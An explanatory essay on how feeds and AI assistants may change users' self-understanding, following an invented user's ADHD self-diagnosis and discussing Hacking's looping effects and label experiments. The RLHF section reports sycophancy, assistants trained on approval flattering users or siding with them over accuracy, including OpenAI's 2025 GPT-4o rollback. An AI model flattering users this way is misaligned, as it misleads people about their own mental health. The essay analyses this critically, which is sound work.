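# How AI recommenders and assistants change the way users understand themselves

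## How feeds and chatbots come to describe their users

Recommenders and AI assistants adapt to their users, and researchers in several fields have asked how much the users change in turn. A recommender is a system that ranks items for each user by predicting how that user will respond, such as the one that orders the videos in a TikTok feed. An assistant is a conversational AI system that runs on a large language model. Examples include ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, as well as companion chatbots like those on Character.AI. Both kinds of system sort or describe people, sometimes only implicitly, which may change how people see themselves or what they want. Psychiatry offers a precedent in what the philosopher Ian Hacking called "looping effects", where a classification changes the people it covers and their changes then alter the classification.

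Dana, an invented user, is 23 and has had trouble concentrating for some months. She reads the same paragraph four times and misses a deadline at work. One evening she watches a short video to the end. In it, a woman blames attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) for losing her keys and wasting afternoons. ADHD is a condition of lasting inattention, restlessness or impulsiveness that begins in childhood. Within two weeks such videos make up much of Dana's feed, though she never searched for them and nobody at the company has decided that she has ADHD. She opens an assistant, types in a page about her school reports, her untidy flat and her unfinished degree, and asks what is wrong with her. The assistant gives a warm, well-organised reply and concludes that her history fits ADHD.

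In *‘Sliding into an abyss’*, a news story about chatbots and mental health, the psychotherapist Matt Hussey described people using chatbots to diagnose themselves with disorders such as ADHD and borderline personality disorder. Some of his clients had brought transcripts of their chats into sessions to tell him he was wrong.

It is hard to tell whether the feed or the assistant changed how Dana sees herself, or whether she would have reached the same view through a friend or a magazine. Nobody recorded how she saw herself in the spring, and we can't observe what she would have thought without the videos. If the systems did change her view, it is also unclear whether they manipulated her or did something closer to what a well-read aunt does when she asks whether Dana has ever thought about ADHD.

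The assistant may well be right. Clinicians have often missed ADHD in girls and women, and if Dana has it, the reply could spare her years of calling herself lazy. But poor concentration also comes with depression, anxiety and lack of sleep. A clinician would look for symptoms that began before age twelve and show up in more than one part of her life. The assistant has only Dana's own account, which she wrote after two weeks of ADHD videos had given her a vocabulary and a sense of which memories were relevant. So the feed and the assistant are not independent sources of evidence, although Dana may feel that one confirms the other.

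### What might change in her

Psychologists call a person's beliefs about their own traits, abilities and conditions their "self-concept", and mostly measure it with questionnaires. Dana might rate from 1 to 7 how well "I am disorganised" describes her, then rate it again three months later. Self-understanding is the broader account she would give of who she is, what is happening to her and why, and it includes her self-concept.

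People can change how they explain a trait while barely changing how they rate it. Suppose Dana rates her disorganisation as a 6 in both March and June, but attributes it to laziness in March and to a disorder in June. The new explanation can affect whether she tries harder, asks her employer for allowances or sees a doctor. Researchers using a questionnaire would detect the change only if they had included an item about conditions or asked her why she was disorganised.

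What Dana wants can change too. A preference is what someone would choose from the options in front of her, such as one video over another or an evening in over an evening out. Values are what a person considers worth wanting, such as honesty or finishing what one starts, and people use them to criticise their own preferences. Dana can prefer another video at one in the morning and still believe that sleep matters more. The line between preferences and values is blurry, and wanting to be thinner could be either, but the distinction matters because platforms record enormous numbers of choices and rarely find out what their users value.

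A preference shift happens when the system serving a user changes what she wants, and it may not change her values. A new self-description can change both. If Dana decides that she has ADHD, she will probably want different videos, and she may also come to think that finishing what she starts was never a fair standard for her.

### How a recommender fills a feed

A large platform holds far too many videos to examine each one closely for each user. A first stage therefore cuts millions of them down to some hundreds or thousands of candidates, often by picking videos that did well with people whose viewing resembled Dana's. A second model then estimates, for every candidate, how likely she is to do various things with it, and the platform combines the estimates into a score. In its simplest form the score is a weighted sum:

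score = w₁ × P(finishes) + w₂ × P(shares) − w₃ × P(swipes away)

Each P is a predicted probability for this user and this video, and the company sets the weights. Suppose finishing has a weight of 1 and sharing a weight of 5, ignoring swiping. If the model predicts a 50% chance that Dana finishes an ADHD video and a 4% chance that she shares it, the video scores 0.70. A cookery video at 40% and 1% scores 0.45 and ranks lower. Whatever Dana does next becomes data for the next round of predictions. She can only finish videos the system shows her, so her record reflects its earlier rankings as well as her own taste.

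This calculation doesn't require determining whether Dana has ADHD. The model only has to predict correctly whether she will finish the video, which she might do because she has the disorder, because she is afraid she has it, or because the presenter is funny. The score is the same in all three cases, though they mean very different things for her. Dana doesn't see how the score is calculated, so a screen full of people describing weeks like hers can easily look like a finding about her.

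### Training on approval, and what memory adds

An assistant, by contrast, puts its description of Dana into words. Its developers begin by training a language model to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of writing, which is where its knowledge of ADHD checklists comes from. They then adjust the model using examples of good replies and judgements about its own replies. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one. From many such choices the developers fit a reward model, a second model that assigns each reply a number r so that

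P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Developers then train the assistant to produce replies with a high r. They apply a penalty to keep it from drifting too far from the model they started with, and the strength of this penalty is usually written β. They also use other signals, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users and ratings that AI systems produce from written guidelines.

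Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, and this kind of training can produce it unintentionally. Raters cannot always check whether a reply is correct, and most people like agreement. Suppose they choose the reply that sides with the user over an otherwise equal one 60% of the time. The two replies then differ in r by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In the standard formulation, training to the optimum would multiply the odds of the agreeable reply by e^(0.41/β). With β at 0.1, odds that began even would end at about 58 to 1, a much stronger preference than the raters' own.

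Real training stops short of the optimum, raters who know a subject will mark down flattering mistakes, and developers test for sycophancy and train against it. Even so, in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it flattered users too much. The company traced part of the problem to an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Experiments are needed to measure how strongly assistants side with users about the users' own character.

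In Dana's case it isn't obvious which reply would be sycophantic. She has half hoped to hear that she has a disorder, though few people would find that flattering, because it would explain a great deal and mean she wasn't lazy. Telling her so isn't necessarily sycophantic either, because it might be true. A better test is to imagine a user with the same school reports and the same unfinished degree who plainly hoped to hear that nothing was wrong. If the chatbot would have reassured that user, it was basing its answer on what the user hoped to hear rather than on her history.

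Many assistants also keep a memory of past chats. Usually, software saves short notes about the user, or looks up passages from old conversations, and adds them to the text the model receives with each new question. The model itself does not change. Suppose that in June an assistant tells Dana only that her history fits ADHD, but the software saves "user has ADHD". When she asks in October why she keeps quarrelling with her sister, the reply may assume she has ADHD, and she may not know that the note exists. The same feature could also help her by sparing her from retelling her story each time, and if a clinician rules out ADHD, a note saying so would keep the assistant from repeating the old guess.

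### How many people ask chatbots about their minds

Many young people now use chatbots in this way. Wong's *More than 1 in 3 US young adults report using generative AI* (2026) summarised a JAMA Network Open survey in which 34.1% of Americans aged 18 to 24 had at some time used a generative AI chatbot for mental health support. In RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, and most of those who had done so had told no one. The figure was 13.1% in a similar RAND survey a year earlier, which is fairly good evidence that use is growing.

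Figures for adults vary with the question and who is asked. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reported that nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. About half of American adults don't use chatbots, so the share among all adults would be smaller. In a Pew Research Center survey of adults in February 2026, 20% of those under 30 used chatbots for emotional support or advice, as did 13% of those aged 30 to 49 and 2% of those over 65, according to Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*. The figure for all adults was 10%, as The Next Web reported. A poll by KFF, a health policy organisation, put the figure at 16% of adults over the past year; WBUR's *Many people now trust AI with their feelings* reported that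 number but cautioned that "psychological support" has no clear definition. Pew's 20% and the 34.1% in Wong's summary cover different age ranges and come from differently worded questions, so the difference between them doesn't show a trend.

Most of these questions are about comfort and advice, but Dana wanted a diagnosis. The closest general figure is that a quarter of American adults use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, which include rashes and sore knees as well as low mood (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). In *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 repeat ChatGPT users in 29 countries what they had used it for, and diagnostic evaluation was one of the seven purposes that emerged.

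Psychologists see some of this at first hand. The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports that 39% of 1,242 licensed US psychologists surveyed in April 2026 had talked with patients who used AI to self-diagnose. This figure counts psychologists, so one with a single such patient weighs the same as one with twenty, and the share of patients who self-diagnose this way could be far smaller. The completion rate was 6.3%, and psychologists with strong feelings about chatbots were perhaps more likely to reply. But the survey does not cover anyone who, like Dana, has not seen a psychologist. *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026) reports on a smaller British poll, in which 197 practitioners had seen a 49% rise over twelve months in the number of patients using AI for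 support.

Surveys of AI use do not show its effects, and use is especially weak evidence of harm here because people in distress are more likely to seek help. *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, a preprint whose figures match those Gawel reported, found that 29.3% of 584 adult AI users had sought emotional support or coping advice from AI. Among those in severe distress, the share was 47.0%. Distress was the main predictor of use. Anxiety about close relationships was also associated with use, but most of that association disappeared once the researchers accounted for distress. The University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (2026) describes a study of nearly 100,000 young adults. Those who asked AI about their health had 52% higher odds of screening positive for anxiety, and 46% higher odds for depression, than those who did not. Anxious people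 may ask more questions, the answers may make people anxious, or something else, such as losing a job, may cause both. According to the university's summary, the findings do not establish causation.

Users' satisfaction is no better as a guide to whether a chatbot gives good advice, because one whose training rewarded it for pleasing people would also be expected to get high ratings. AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026) reports that 91.7% of the young people in the RAND study who had used chatbots for advice found it helpful, and suggests that this might reflect a bias towards affirmation. Only one of the 270 people whom Luo and colleagues studied rated ChatGPT as not helpful at all, but the researchers had recruited people who kept going back to it, so the sample left out those who tried it once and disliked it.

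Outsiders see both benefits and harms in chatbot use. Among psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 68% told the American Psychological Association that patients felt supported or validated, 41% that patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills, and 36% that patients were becoming dependent to some degree. The general public is more pessimistic. In *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), 36% of adults thought chatbots did more to hurt than to help people who use them for support with depression, 17% thought the reverse, and a third were not sure. These are opinions about other people. Estimating the effect on Dana would require knowing how her view of herself would have developed without the videos and the chat, which no survey of who uses chatbots can show.

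## Ian Hacking's account of how classifications change people

If learning about ADHD changes Dana, then a description can change the person it describes. Ian Hacking (1936–2023), a Canadian philosopher already known for his work on probability and the natural sciences, began to address how this happens in 1983. His answer starts from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's point that people do things intentionally only under some description. A man working a pump handle may, with the same movement, fill a cistern and annoy his neighbour with the squeak. If he has never noticed the squeak, he intends only to fill the cistern.

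When a new description comes into use, people can intend things they could not have intended before. Dana can ask her employer for allowances as someone with ADHD, join a group for adults who have it, or decide not to be that sort of person. A woman with the same habits in 1950 could not have done any of these things.

In *Kinds of People*, Hacking (2007) explained that a new scientific classification may bring a new kind of person into being, in the sense that people now experience themselves that way and live accordingly. He called this "making up people". He had earlier compared categories of people to gloves rather than horses (discussed in Epoché Magazine, 2018). People make gloves to fit their idea of a glove, whereas horses existed before anyone had a word for them.

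People may try to match the description of their category, overdo it, resist it or ignore it. The loop closes when they change enough that the category no longer fits them. Psychiatrists, teachers or officials then revise their understanding of the group and apply it to the next people they classify. Hacking therefore described the people whom the human sciences study as "moving targets".

New descriptions make new intentions possible, almost as a matter of logic. It is a question of fact whether anyone takes up those possibilities and whether experts revise anything in response. Hacking expected no two cases to have the same history.

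In his 1999 book *The Social Construction of What?*, Hacking used the term "interactive kinds" for categories that can change their members in this way. He contrasted them with "indifferent kinds" such as quark, because calling a particle a quark does not change how it behaves.

### Multiple personality, from rarity to epidemic

Hacking's best-known case is multiple personality, a diagnosis for people who seemed to have two or more distinct personalities that took turns in control, often with no memory of one another. *Hinsides sant eller falskt* (2014), a Norwegian article that draws on his work, reports that as late as 1972 clinicians regarded the condition as a curiosity, with fewer than a dozen documented cases in fifty years, but that by 1982 people were speaking of an epidemic. Ten years later, Hacking wrote, every sizable North American town had hundreds of such patients in treatment.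 The increase was clearly enormous, but its rate can't be calculated because the early figure is a count of documented cases and the later one is an impression.

The rise in multiple personality diagnoses began with a few sensational cases around 1970, which books, films and television made famous. A few psychiatrists started to make the diagnosis, and more and more unhappy people showed the symptoms. At first they had the symptoms that doctors expected, including two or three personalities each, but within a decade the average was seventeen. Drawing out further personalities, or "alters", became part of the therapy, and the larger numbers became part of the standard picture of the disorder. Psychiatrists also came to attribute the disorder to sexual abuse in early childhood that patients had since repressed, and patients recovered memories that fit this explanation. This history doesn't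 establish which of those memories were true. In 1983 Hacking had confidently said that there would never be "split bars" for people with multiple personalities, as there were gay bars, but in 1991 he went to one.

The number of patients could have risen because doctors had learned to recognise a condition that had always existed, but that doesn't easily explain why the typical patient changed so much in ten years. The growing number of alters is better evidence of a loop. But if therapists were asking for more alters, some of the increase may reflect what they asked for rather than how patients had come to see themselves. Hacking's evidence is also historical, with no comparison group of similar patients who had never heard of the diagnosis.

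Hacking tried to avoid the dispute over whether multiple personality disorder was real. Believers in the diagnosis and sceptics can agree that nobody in 1955 lived and understood themselves as a "multiple", and that by 1985 many people did. His account of making up people needed only this claim, and he thought the looping effect worked through this change in how people understood themselves. Both sides would reject the stronger claim that there were no multiple personalities in 1955 and many in 1985. Believers think such people existed in 1955 without a diagnosis, and sceptics think there were no real cases in 1985 either.

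In 1994 the American Psychiatric Association renamed multiple personality disorder "dissociative identity disorder." Cosmos Institute's *Making and Breaking Human Kinds* says the change was meant to prevent mistaken diagnoses and led to a sharp fall in recorded cases. Hacking put more weight on changing symptoms, as clinicians stopped expecting wholly separate personalities and patients stopped presenting them. The new name seems unlikely to have caused such a fall on its own, since therapists in the mid-1990s were also facing lawsuits over recovered memories.

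### The five elements, and an older epidemic

Hacking faulted Nietzsche for writing as if names "work their magic by themselves", and admitted that philosophers, himself included, pay too much attention to words. To correct for this, he listed five interacting elements: the classification, the people in it, institutions, knowledge and experts. For multiple personality, the institutions included clinics, an international society, weekend courses for therapists and the afternoon talk shows of Oprah Winfrey and Geraldo Rivera. By "knowledge" he meant whatever people accepted as known at the time, such as the claim that 5% of the population had the disorder. A claim like this can change people just as effectively when it is false, as long as enough people believe it.

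Hacking called this framework banal, and it makes no predictions, but it is useful as a checklist because a loop can speed up or stall at any of its five elements. For example, when a patient told a doctor in Ontario that she had multiple personality, he asked for her health insurance card. It had one name and one photograph on it, and he said that this was the person he was treating. Hacking thought that if the doctor convinced her, she would probably become a very different person than she would have under a doctor who believed in the diagnosis.

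His other long study, *Mad Travelers* (1998), concerns an epidemic of fugue, or compulsive travelling, that lasted from 1887 to 1909. It began in Bordeaux with Albert Dadas, a gas fitter who would leave his work and walk as far as Moscow. Afterwards he could recall his journeys only under hypnosis. After the doctor Philippe Tissié described him in an 1887 thesis, other doctors found similar men, first in France and then in Italy and Germany.

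Hacking called fugue a "transient mental illness", meaning one that exists only at a certain time and place, and looked for the conditions that let it thrive. The diagnosis fit into existing medical debates about hysteria and epilepsy. Travel was a fashionable pleasure but also, in the form of vagrancy, a public fear. Conscription and identity checks brought wandering men to the authorities' attention, and fugue gave those men an escape they could not otherwise have had. When conditions like these changed, the illness faded. This account is plausible, but Hacking identified the conditions afterwards, and it is hard to tell from a single epidemic which of them mattered.

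### Learning the label, or meeting people who have

Dana may learn that she fits a category and start to see herself differently. Or other people may learn that she fits it and treat her differently, whether or not she knows. Hacking's argument about intentions explains only the first effect, but he accepted that categories also affect people through how others treat them.

Hacking's main example is young children with autism, whom he called an "inaccessible kind" because they cannot take in how doctors have classified them. The loop instead runs through relatives and remedial workers, as Millard (2016) notes in *Concepts, Diagnosis and the History of Medicine*. It also runs through school services, where officials use criteria to pick out the children who need help, and over time those criteria come to define what counts as autistic. In *Making Up People*, published in the London Review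 of Books, Hacking mentions a rival view that "ideas do not change people" and that only behavioural or pharmaceutical treatments do.

Putting a problem into words can change it before anyone else does anything. *Problem-sustaining patterns*, a paper on redesigning the concept of mental disorder, describes a client who works out with a practitioner what she has been afraid of. The next time the fear comes, she is more aware of it and feels it partly in the terms they used. Her symptoms may get worse for a while and still become easier to treat. In other cases, someone who sees that her own attempts to solve a problem are keeping it going may stop, and most of the problem goes away. A new description can therefore help or harm, and we can't predict from Hacking's theory which it will do.

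In ordinary life the two routes mix. Dana tells her manager that she has ADHD, the manager moves her to a quieter desk, she concentrates better, and she takes the improvement as confirmation that she has ADHD. Researchers can separate the routes in experiments by giving a label only to the person or only to those around her. Much of the sorting that recommenders do puts people in categories they never see, so it can change them only through how they are treated.

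### Dogs, bacteria and biology

Hacking at first thought that looping distinguished categories of people from the categories of natural science. Cooper (2004), in *Why Hacking is wrong about human kinds*, disputed this, and critics have pointed to similar loops in animals and microbes, which can also change when people classify them. Shepherds bred from the dogs they considered good herders, the dogs got better at herding, and breeders narrowed their idea of a sheepdog. Doctors use antibiotics against bacteria they identify as dangerous. Resistant strains survive, and microbiologists then need a new category such as MRSA, methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus*.

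Hacking could answer that neither the dog nor the bacterium knows how anyone has classified it. But an infant with autism doesn't know either, and he wanted to include infants, so he can't make awareness a requirement for looping. Without that requirement, the bacterium counts too. He might require instead that somebody in the chain acts under the description, as the infant's parents do, but breeders and doctors also do that, so the requirement wouldn't exclude the dog or the bacterium.

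By 2007 Hacking had given up the distinction, though not for Cooper's reasons. He thought she had missed a deeper fault, that neither "human kinds" nor "natural kinds" picks out a class clear enough to compare with the other. His new position was "Interaction, yes, but interactive kinds as a distinct class, no." Tsou (2007) also objected that Hacking never made clear whether interactive kinds were classifications or the things classified. "Interactive kind" remains a convenient name for a category whose members can react to it, as long as nobody takes the name to mean that the category has no basis in biology.

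Hacking believed that autism almost certainly had neurological and genetic causes, and he thought it absurd to say that there were no autistic children before Leo Kanner described infantile autism in 1943. Yet he also thought that the category had looped. Some of the children diagnosed after 1943 grew up, acquired language and social skills, and became adults who did not fit Kanner's original description. They gave others the idea of a high-functioning autistic person. Adults who had never been diagnosed then recognised themselves in that idea, and the group grew quickly.

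An early survey in Camberwell, London, found 4.5 autistic children per 10,000, while American surveys in 2006 found 57. Looping is only one possible reason for the difference. Schools and doctors had also become more alert to autism, and its definition had widened from a set of core symptoms to a spectrum.

Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, criticises Hacking for holding that looping makes human categories inherently unstable and rules out reliable predictions about the people in them. Tsou replies that some of these categories are biological kinds, and his earlier paper discussed schizophrenia and depression as examples. If the same mechanism keeps producing the same core symptoms, a doctor can predict a good deal from the diagnosis even while patients change their minds about what it means. This seems right, but a mechanism may determine only part of what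 people believe about a category. Whatever causes autism may determine a child's early difficulties with language but not whether, as an adult, she hides the diagnosis or campaigns openly as an autistic person.

Looping can also make a category more stable, because people who grow up with a description may come to fit it. For example, Hacking traced the modern Western link between suicide and depression, and the idea that an attempt is a cry for help, to medical and statistical work that began around 1825. He thought this knowledge was true of the people it describes, but had become true fairly recently, as they grew up with its meanings.

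### Labelling theory and a historian's objection

Sociologists had been making related claims for decades. Labelling theorists such as Edwin Lemert argued that people who acquire a label like "delinquent" or "mentally ill" tend to behave more as others expect someone with that label to behave. Lemert distinguished a person's first rule-breaking from the deviance that develops once others treat them as deviant.

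*The role of clinicians in the looping effect* (Gauld, Nicolle and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes looping from labelling theory, in which people move towards a fixed stereotype. In Hacking's account, people may also go beyond the stereotype or reject it, and their response can change the label itself. Patients with multiple personality first conformed to the stereotype, as labelling theorists would expect, and then went beyond it. Labelling theory has the advantage of making a riskier prediction, because it loses support if newly labelled people do not move towards the stereotype, whereas Hacking's account allows for conformity, exaggeration, resistance and indifference. A claim that a category is looping therefore needs evidence that both the people and the category have changed.

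Chris Millard, a historian of medicine, makes this permissiveness part of a larger objection. He points out that on Hacking's account everybody loops, anywhere and at any time, which is an oddly universal claim for a philosopher who denied that human nature is fixed. Millard traces the idea to a particular period in twentieth-century social science. Margaret Mead assumed in her anthropology of the 1920s a "malleable humanity" that each culture shapes in its own way, and after the Second World War sociologists such as Erving Goffman described social life as a performance of roles. Hacking acknowledged his debt to Goffman.

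Millard compares "making up people" to Munchausen syndrome, in which people fake or induce illness in themselves to become patients. The London physician Richard Asher named the syndrome in 1951 but could not explain it, and wrote of its "apparent senselessness". In the same year, the sociologist Talcott Parsons described the "sick role", the exemptions and duties that a society gives to ill people. Doctors gradually came to explain Munchausen patients as people who wanted that role. Historians of medicine generally refuse to diagnose the syndrome in earlier centuries, because it makes sense only in light of these ideas about roles. Millard argues that "making up people" depends on the same ideas, so historians should be just as wary of applying it to Renaissance lords or ancient Greeks.

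Millard does not say that this makes Hacking wrong about the present, and the origin of a concept doesn't settle whether it is true. The germ theory of disease dates from the nineteenth century, but bacteria killed people long before then. Millard could reply that identities, unlike bacteria, depend on how people think about themselves. The objection causes the most difficulty for Hacking's own work on fugue, because Dadas's travels came before all of this sociology. Even there, a historian can ask whether men began to travel in Dadas's way after doctors publicised his case, without assuming that the men saw their lives as roles.

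Munchausen patients are also an unusual test of looping, because most of them never accept the diagnosis. They seek a different one, such as acute abdominal disease. But doctors who made the diagnosis called for blacklists and warned other hospitals, so the label could change how staff treated patients who denied it.

### When the people classified cannot alter the category

A classification can change people even when their responses don't change the classification. Gauld and colleagues call this a "looping break" and look for it at two levels. In the consulting room, a clinician may fail to learn from how a patient responds to a diagnosis. In their example, a patient with bipolar disorder has learned to notice the early signs of a manic episode, such as growing irritability. If the clinician dismisses her warning, nobody adjusts her treatment, and the clinician's idea of the disorder stays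 the same. At the level of the diagnostic manual, committees may revise a category without hearing from the people in it. Revision is slow in any case. Nineteen years passed between the fourth and fifth editions of the American manual, the DSM.

Gauld and colleagues blame these breaks on epistemic injustice, which occurs when a clinician gives a patient's word too little weight out of prejudice, or when patients lack the concepts to understand their experience and explain it to others. *Looping effects and the cognitive source of epistemic injustices*, a simulation study, models how a patient and a clinician form beliefs about a diagnosis from each other's signals, and how they can fail to agree when one has less credibility. A simulation can show that this mechanism is possible, but not how common it is in clinics.

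To summarise their account, Gauld and colleagues write the looping effect L as a sum:

L = f(Cr, Pr) + g(Ex, N)

Here f stands for the interaction between a clinician's role, Cr, and a patient's responses, Pr, while g stands for the interaction between experts, Ex, and revisions of the manual, N. None of these terms has a unit or a measured value, so the equation is shorthand rather than a model. The plus sign also fits poorly with their argument that a true looping effect requires an eventual revision of the category, because a sum can be nonzero even when one of its parts is zero.

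Autistic campaigners lobbied the group revising the autism category for the DSM's fifth edition, although Gauld and colleagues judge that patients' testimony still carries fairly little weight. That edition dropped Asperger's syndrome as a separate diagnosis and placed people with that diagnosis on the autism spectrum, which changed how some of them saw themselves.

The same edition relaxed the rule on when ADHD must begin, from before age seven to before age twelve. Gauld and colleagues conjecture that patients may have contributed to changes in the ADHD category by describing features that clinicians had overlooked. Research findings, professional interests and drug companies also influence the manual, so a revision alone does not show that the people in the category caused it.

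Not every failure to revise a classification involves an injustice. Experts may hear patients out and reject what they say for good reasons, and Gauld and colleagues accept that clinicians should examine patients' accounts critically. Someone who does not know which category she is in cannot object to it, however fair-minded the experts are.

### Categories that spread, and theories that loop

Categories can also change by widening. In *Looping effects and the expanding concept of mental disorder*, the psychologist Nick Haslam compared successive editions of the DSM and concluded that the meaning of mental disorder had changed more through widening than through looping. This is an example of concept creep, in which harm-related concepts gradually extend to milder cases. Widening and looping can reinforce each other. If a wider definition includes people with milder difficulties, and they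 come to describe their lives in its terms, the typical case becomes milder and a further widening looks natural. But a committee can widen a definition on its own initiative, so a longer list of disorders is not in itself evidence of looping.

Others have applied Hacking's idea to society as a whole. Te Meerman, Veldmeijer and Beeker (2026), in *Philosophical Psychology*, base their five-step model of "psychiatrization" on the looping effect. Psychiatrization is the process by which psychiatric ideas and institutions come to affect more people and more areas of life. At this scale, people can respond to a category without having the diagnosis themselves. For example, a parent or teacher who has read about ADHD may see a restless child differently.

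Alex Gillespie and Brady Wagoner argue that psychological theories loop as classifications do. LSE's *Looping effects in psychology* (2025) summarises their typology, which sorts these effects by whether people's knowledge of a theory weakens or strengthens it, and whether anyone intended that result. People who learn about a cognitive bias may resist it, so the theory describes them less well. Teaching a memory technique has the opposite effect, because more people then use it successfully. Theories meant to predict and control behaviour often backfire once people know about them, while people tend to adopt theories that give them more control over their own lives.

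Gillespie and Wagoner also suggest that looping may explain why some published psychology experiments do not produce the original result when repeated. Small samples and selective publication can cause the same failures without any change in people. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by testing whether an effect has faded mainly among participants who already knew the theory. If the effect is just as weak among people who had never heard of the theory, looping is probably not the reason.

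## What psychiatric labels do to the people who take them on

A category can loop only if it first changes the people in it, and psychologists can test that step on its own. The main difficulty is that people who take on a label usually differed from everyone else beforehand. A student who calls herself depressed has probably been unhappier, or unhappy for longer, than one who doesn't, so a simple comparison would make the label appear to have caused the unhappiness. Researchers address this by assigning labels or lessons at random or, less reliably, by comparing people with and without the label who report equal distress.

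### A label on a borderline case

*Effects of diagnostic labels on perceptions of marginal cases of mental ill-health* (Altmann, Fleischer and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of stating a diagnosis when it is unclear whether someone has a disorder. Participants read short descriptions of people whose problems earlier readers had rated about halfway between having a disorder and not having one. For half the participants, the descriptions opened with a diagnosis. The other half read the same descriptions without it.

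In the first experiment, 261 Americans each read about mild cases of depression, bipolar disorder and generalised anxiety. On five-point scales, a diagnostic label raised empathy from 3.15 to 3.43, the belief that the person should have professional treatment from 3.81 to 4.13, and the belief that the problems would last from 2.74 to 3.11. The bipolar disorder label accounted for most of these increases, and the anxiety label made no consistent difference. The researchers suggest that people already take familiar conditions seriously without a label.

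In the second experiment, 684 participants each read one description of post-traumatic stress disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder or binge eating. The label again increased support for treatment (from 3.91 to 4.05). It also increased support for special allowances at work, university and home (from 2.44 to 2.56) and reduced how much control participants thought the person had over the problem (from 3.17 to 3.01). The test statistics imply differences of roughly 0.2 standard deviations for treatment and allowances and just under 0.3 for control, which psychologists would call small. The effect on empathy did not recur, and the label didn't lead participants to see the problem as more central to who the person was.

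Because Altmann and colleagues assigned the labels at random, the labels must have caused these differences. But the participants were judging a stranger described in a paragraph. The results are better evidence of how Dana's manager might react to hearing that she has ADHD than of how Dana would, since she has 23 years of other information about herself.

### An ADHD workshop for healthy students

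In *Inform and do no harm*, Sandra, Segal and colleagues (2025) studied what people believe about themselves. They recruited 18- to 25-year-olds at and around a Toronto university who had no psychiatric diagnosis and scored below 18 out of 24 on an ADHD screening questionnaire. They randomly assigned small groups to one of three workshops. The first taught about ADHD using statistics, "hidden signs" and a video in which a well-known advocate told her own story. The second began with ten minutes on the nocebo effect, in which people who expect symptoms come to notice or develop them, and then covered the same ADHD material. The third, the control, covered nightmares, sleep paralysis and lucid dreams. The final sample was 215 people, about seventy per workshop.

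All participants rated the statement "I believe I have ADHD" from 1 to 5. In the ADHD workshop group, the share giving it a 3 or higher rose from 28% before the workshop to 58% immediately afterwards, while in the control group it went from 29% to 27%. A week later, the share was 52% in the workshop group and 30% in the control group. Among those who had also learned about the nocebo effect, it rose only from 26% to 41%, and after a week it was 35%, which the researchers could not distinguish from the control group.

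This is a large effect for half an hour in a classroom, though 3 is the midpoint of the scale, so some of the 58% had only moved from disagreeing to being unsure. At the end of the ADHD workshop, participants also wrote about whether they related to the symptoms and whether these might mean they had ADHD, so some of the increase may come from this exercise rather than the information. The increase probably doesn't come from students guessing what the researchers wanted, because only 12 were suspicious and leaving them out made no difference.

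Sandra and colleagues call these self-diagnoses false, and they are probably right about most of them. But they admitted people who scored up to 17 on the questionnaire, whose usual cut-off for risk of ADHD is 14, so a few participants may have recognised a condition they really had. If many had, the people with more symptoms at the start should have been the ones who changed their minds, and they weren't.

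### A lower threshold or a better eye

Awareness teaching is supposed to help people recognise disorders, so a rise in self-diagnosis could mean that it is working. In *Public awareness of mental illness*, Haslam and Tse (2024) distinguish two things that such teaching can change. They define mental health literacy as how accurately someone can tell whether a problem is a disorder, and concept breadth as how readily someone calls a problem a disorder. Concept creep increases breadth across a society, whether or not people become more accurate. In *Individual differences in the expansiveness of mental disorder concepts*, Tse and Haslam (2023) measure breadth "vertically", by how severe a problem has to be before someone calls it a disorder, and "horizontally", by how many kinds of problem they count as disorders.

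The distinction comes from signal detection theory, which also gives a measure of accuracy:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of real cases that a person labels as a disorder, and F is the share of non-cases that she labels as one. The function z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. If she lowers her threshold for applying the label, H and F both rise while d′ stays the same.

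Australian figures illustrate this. In *Testing the diagnostic expansion hypothesis with a population-based survey*, Reavley, Jorm and colleagues (2025) asked 6,142 people from a random national panel what, if anything, was wrong with a person called Sam. When Sam had major depression, 68.6% said depression. When Sam had some symptoms but too few for a diagnosis, 47.7% did. If we treat all these respondents as a single judge, d′, a measure of how well they tell the two cases apart, is about 0.54. With the same d′ but a threshold low enough that 60% labelled the milder case, about 79% would label the serious one. They would miss fewer ill people without getting better at telling the two cases apart. The calculation also assumes that the diagnostic manual draws the line between the cases in the right place, which is disputable.

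Reavley and colleagues found many errors in both directions. One in five respondents labelled Sam as depressed when Sam was well and only had a family history of depression. Nearly a quarter did not mention depression when Sam had major depression and suicidal thoughts.

A lower threshold produces more false alarms than one might expect, because most people don't have any given disorder. Suppose that 30 in every 1,000 adults have ADHD. A campaign raises the share of them who recognise it from 50% to 80%, but also raises the share of other adults who wrongly think they have it from 5% to 10%. For every 1,000 adults, nine more correctly recognise that they have ADHD, while nearly fifty more wrongly think they do. Whether the campaign does more harm than good depends on how harmful a wrong self-diagnosis is, which could range from an afternoon's worry to years of treatment for the wrong condition.

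People's thresholds for what counts as mental illness can also shift without any teaching. Reavley and colleagues describe an experiment by Speerforck's group in which 138 students decided whether statements about a person indicated mental illness. Students who saw fewer clear cases of illness were more likely to count ambiguous and even healthy statements as signs of it. They seem to have judged each statement against the others they had seen.

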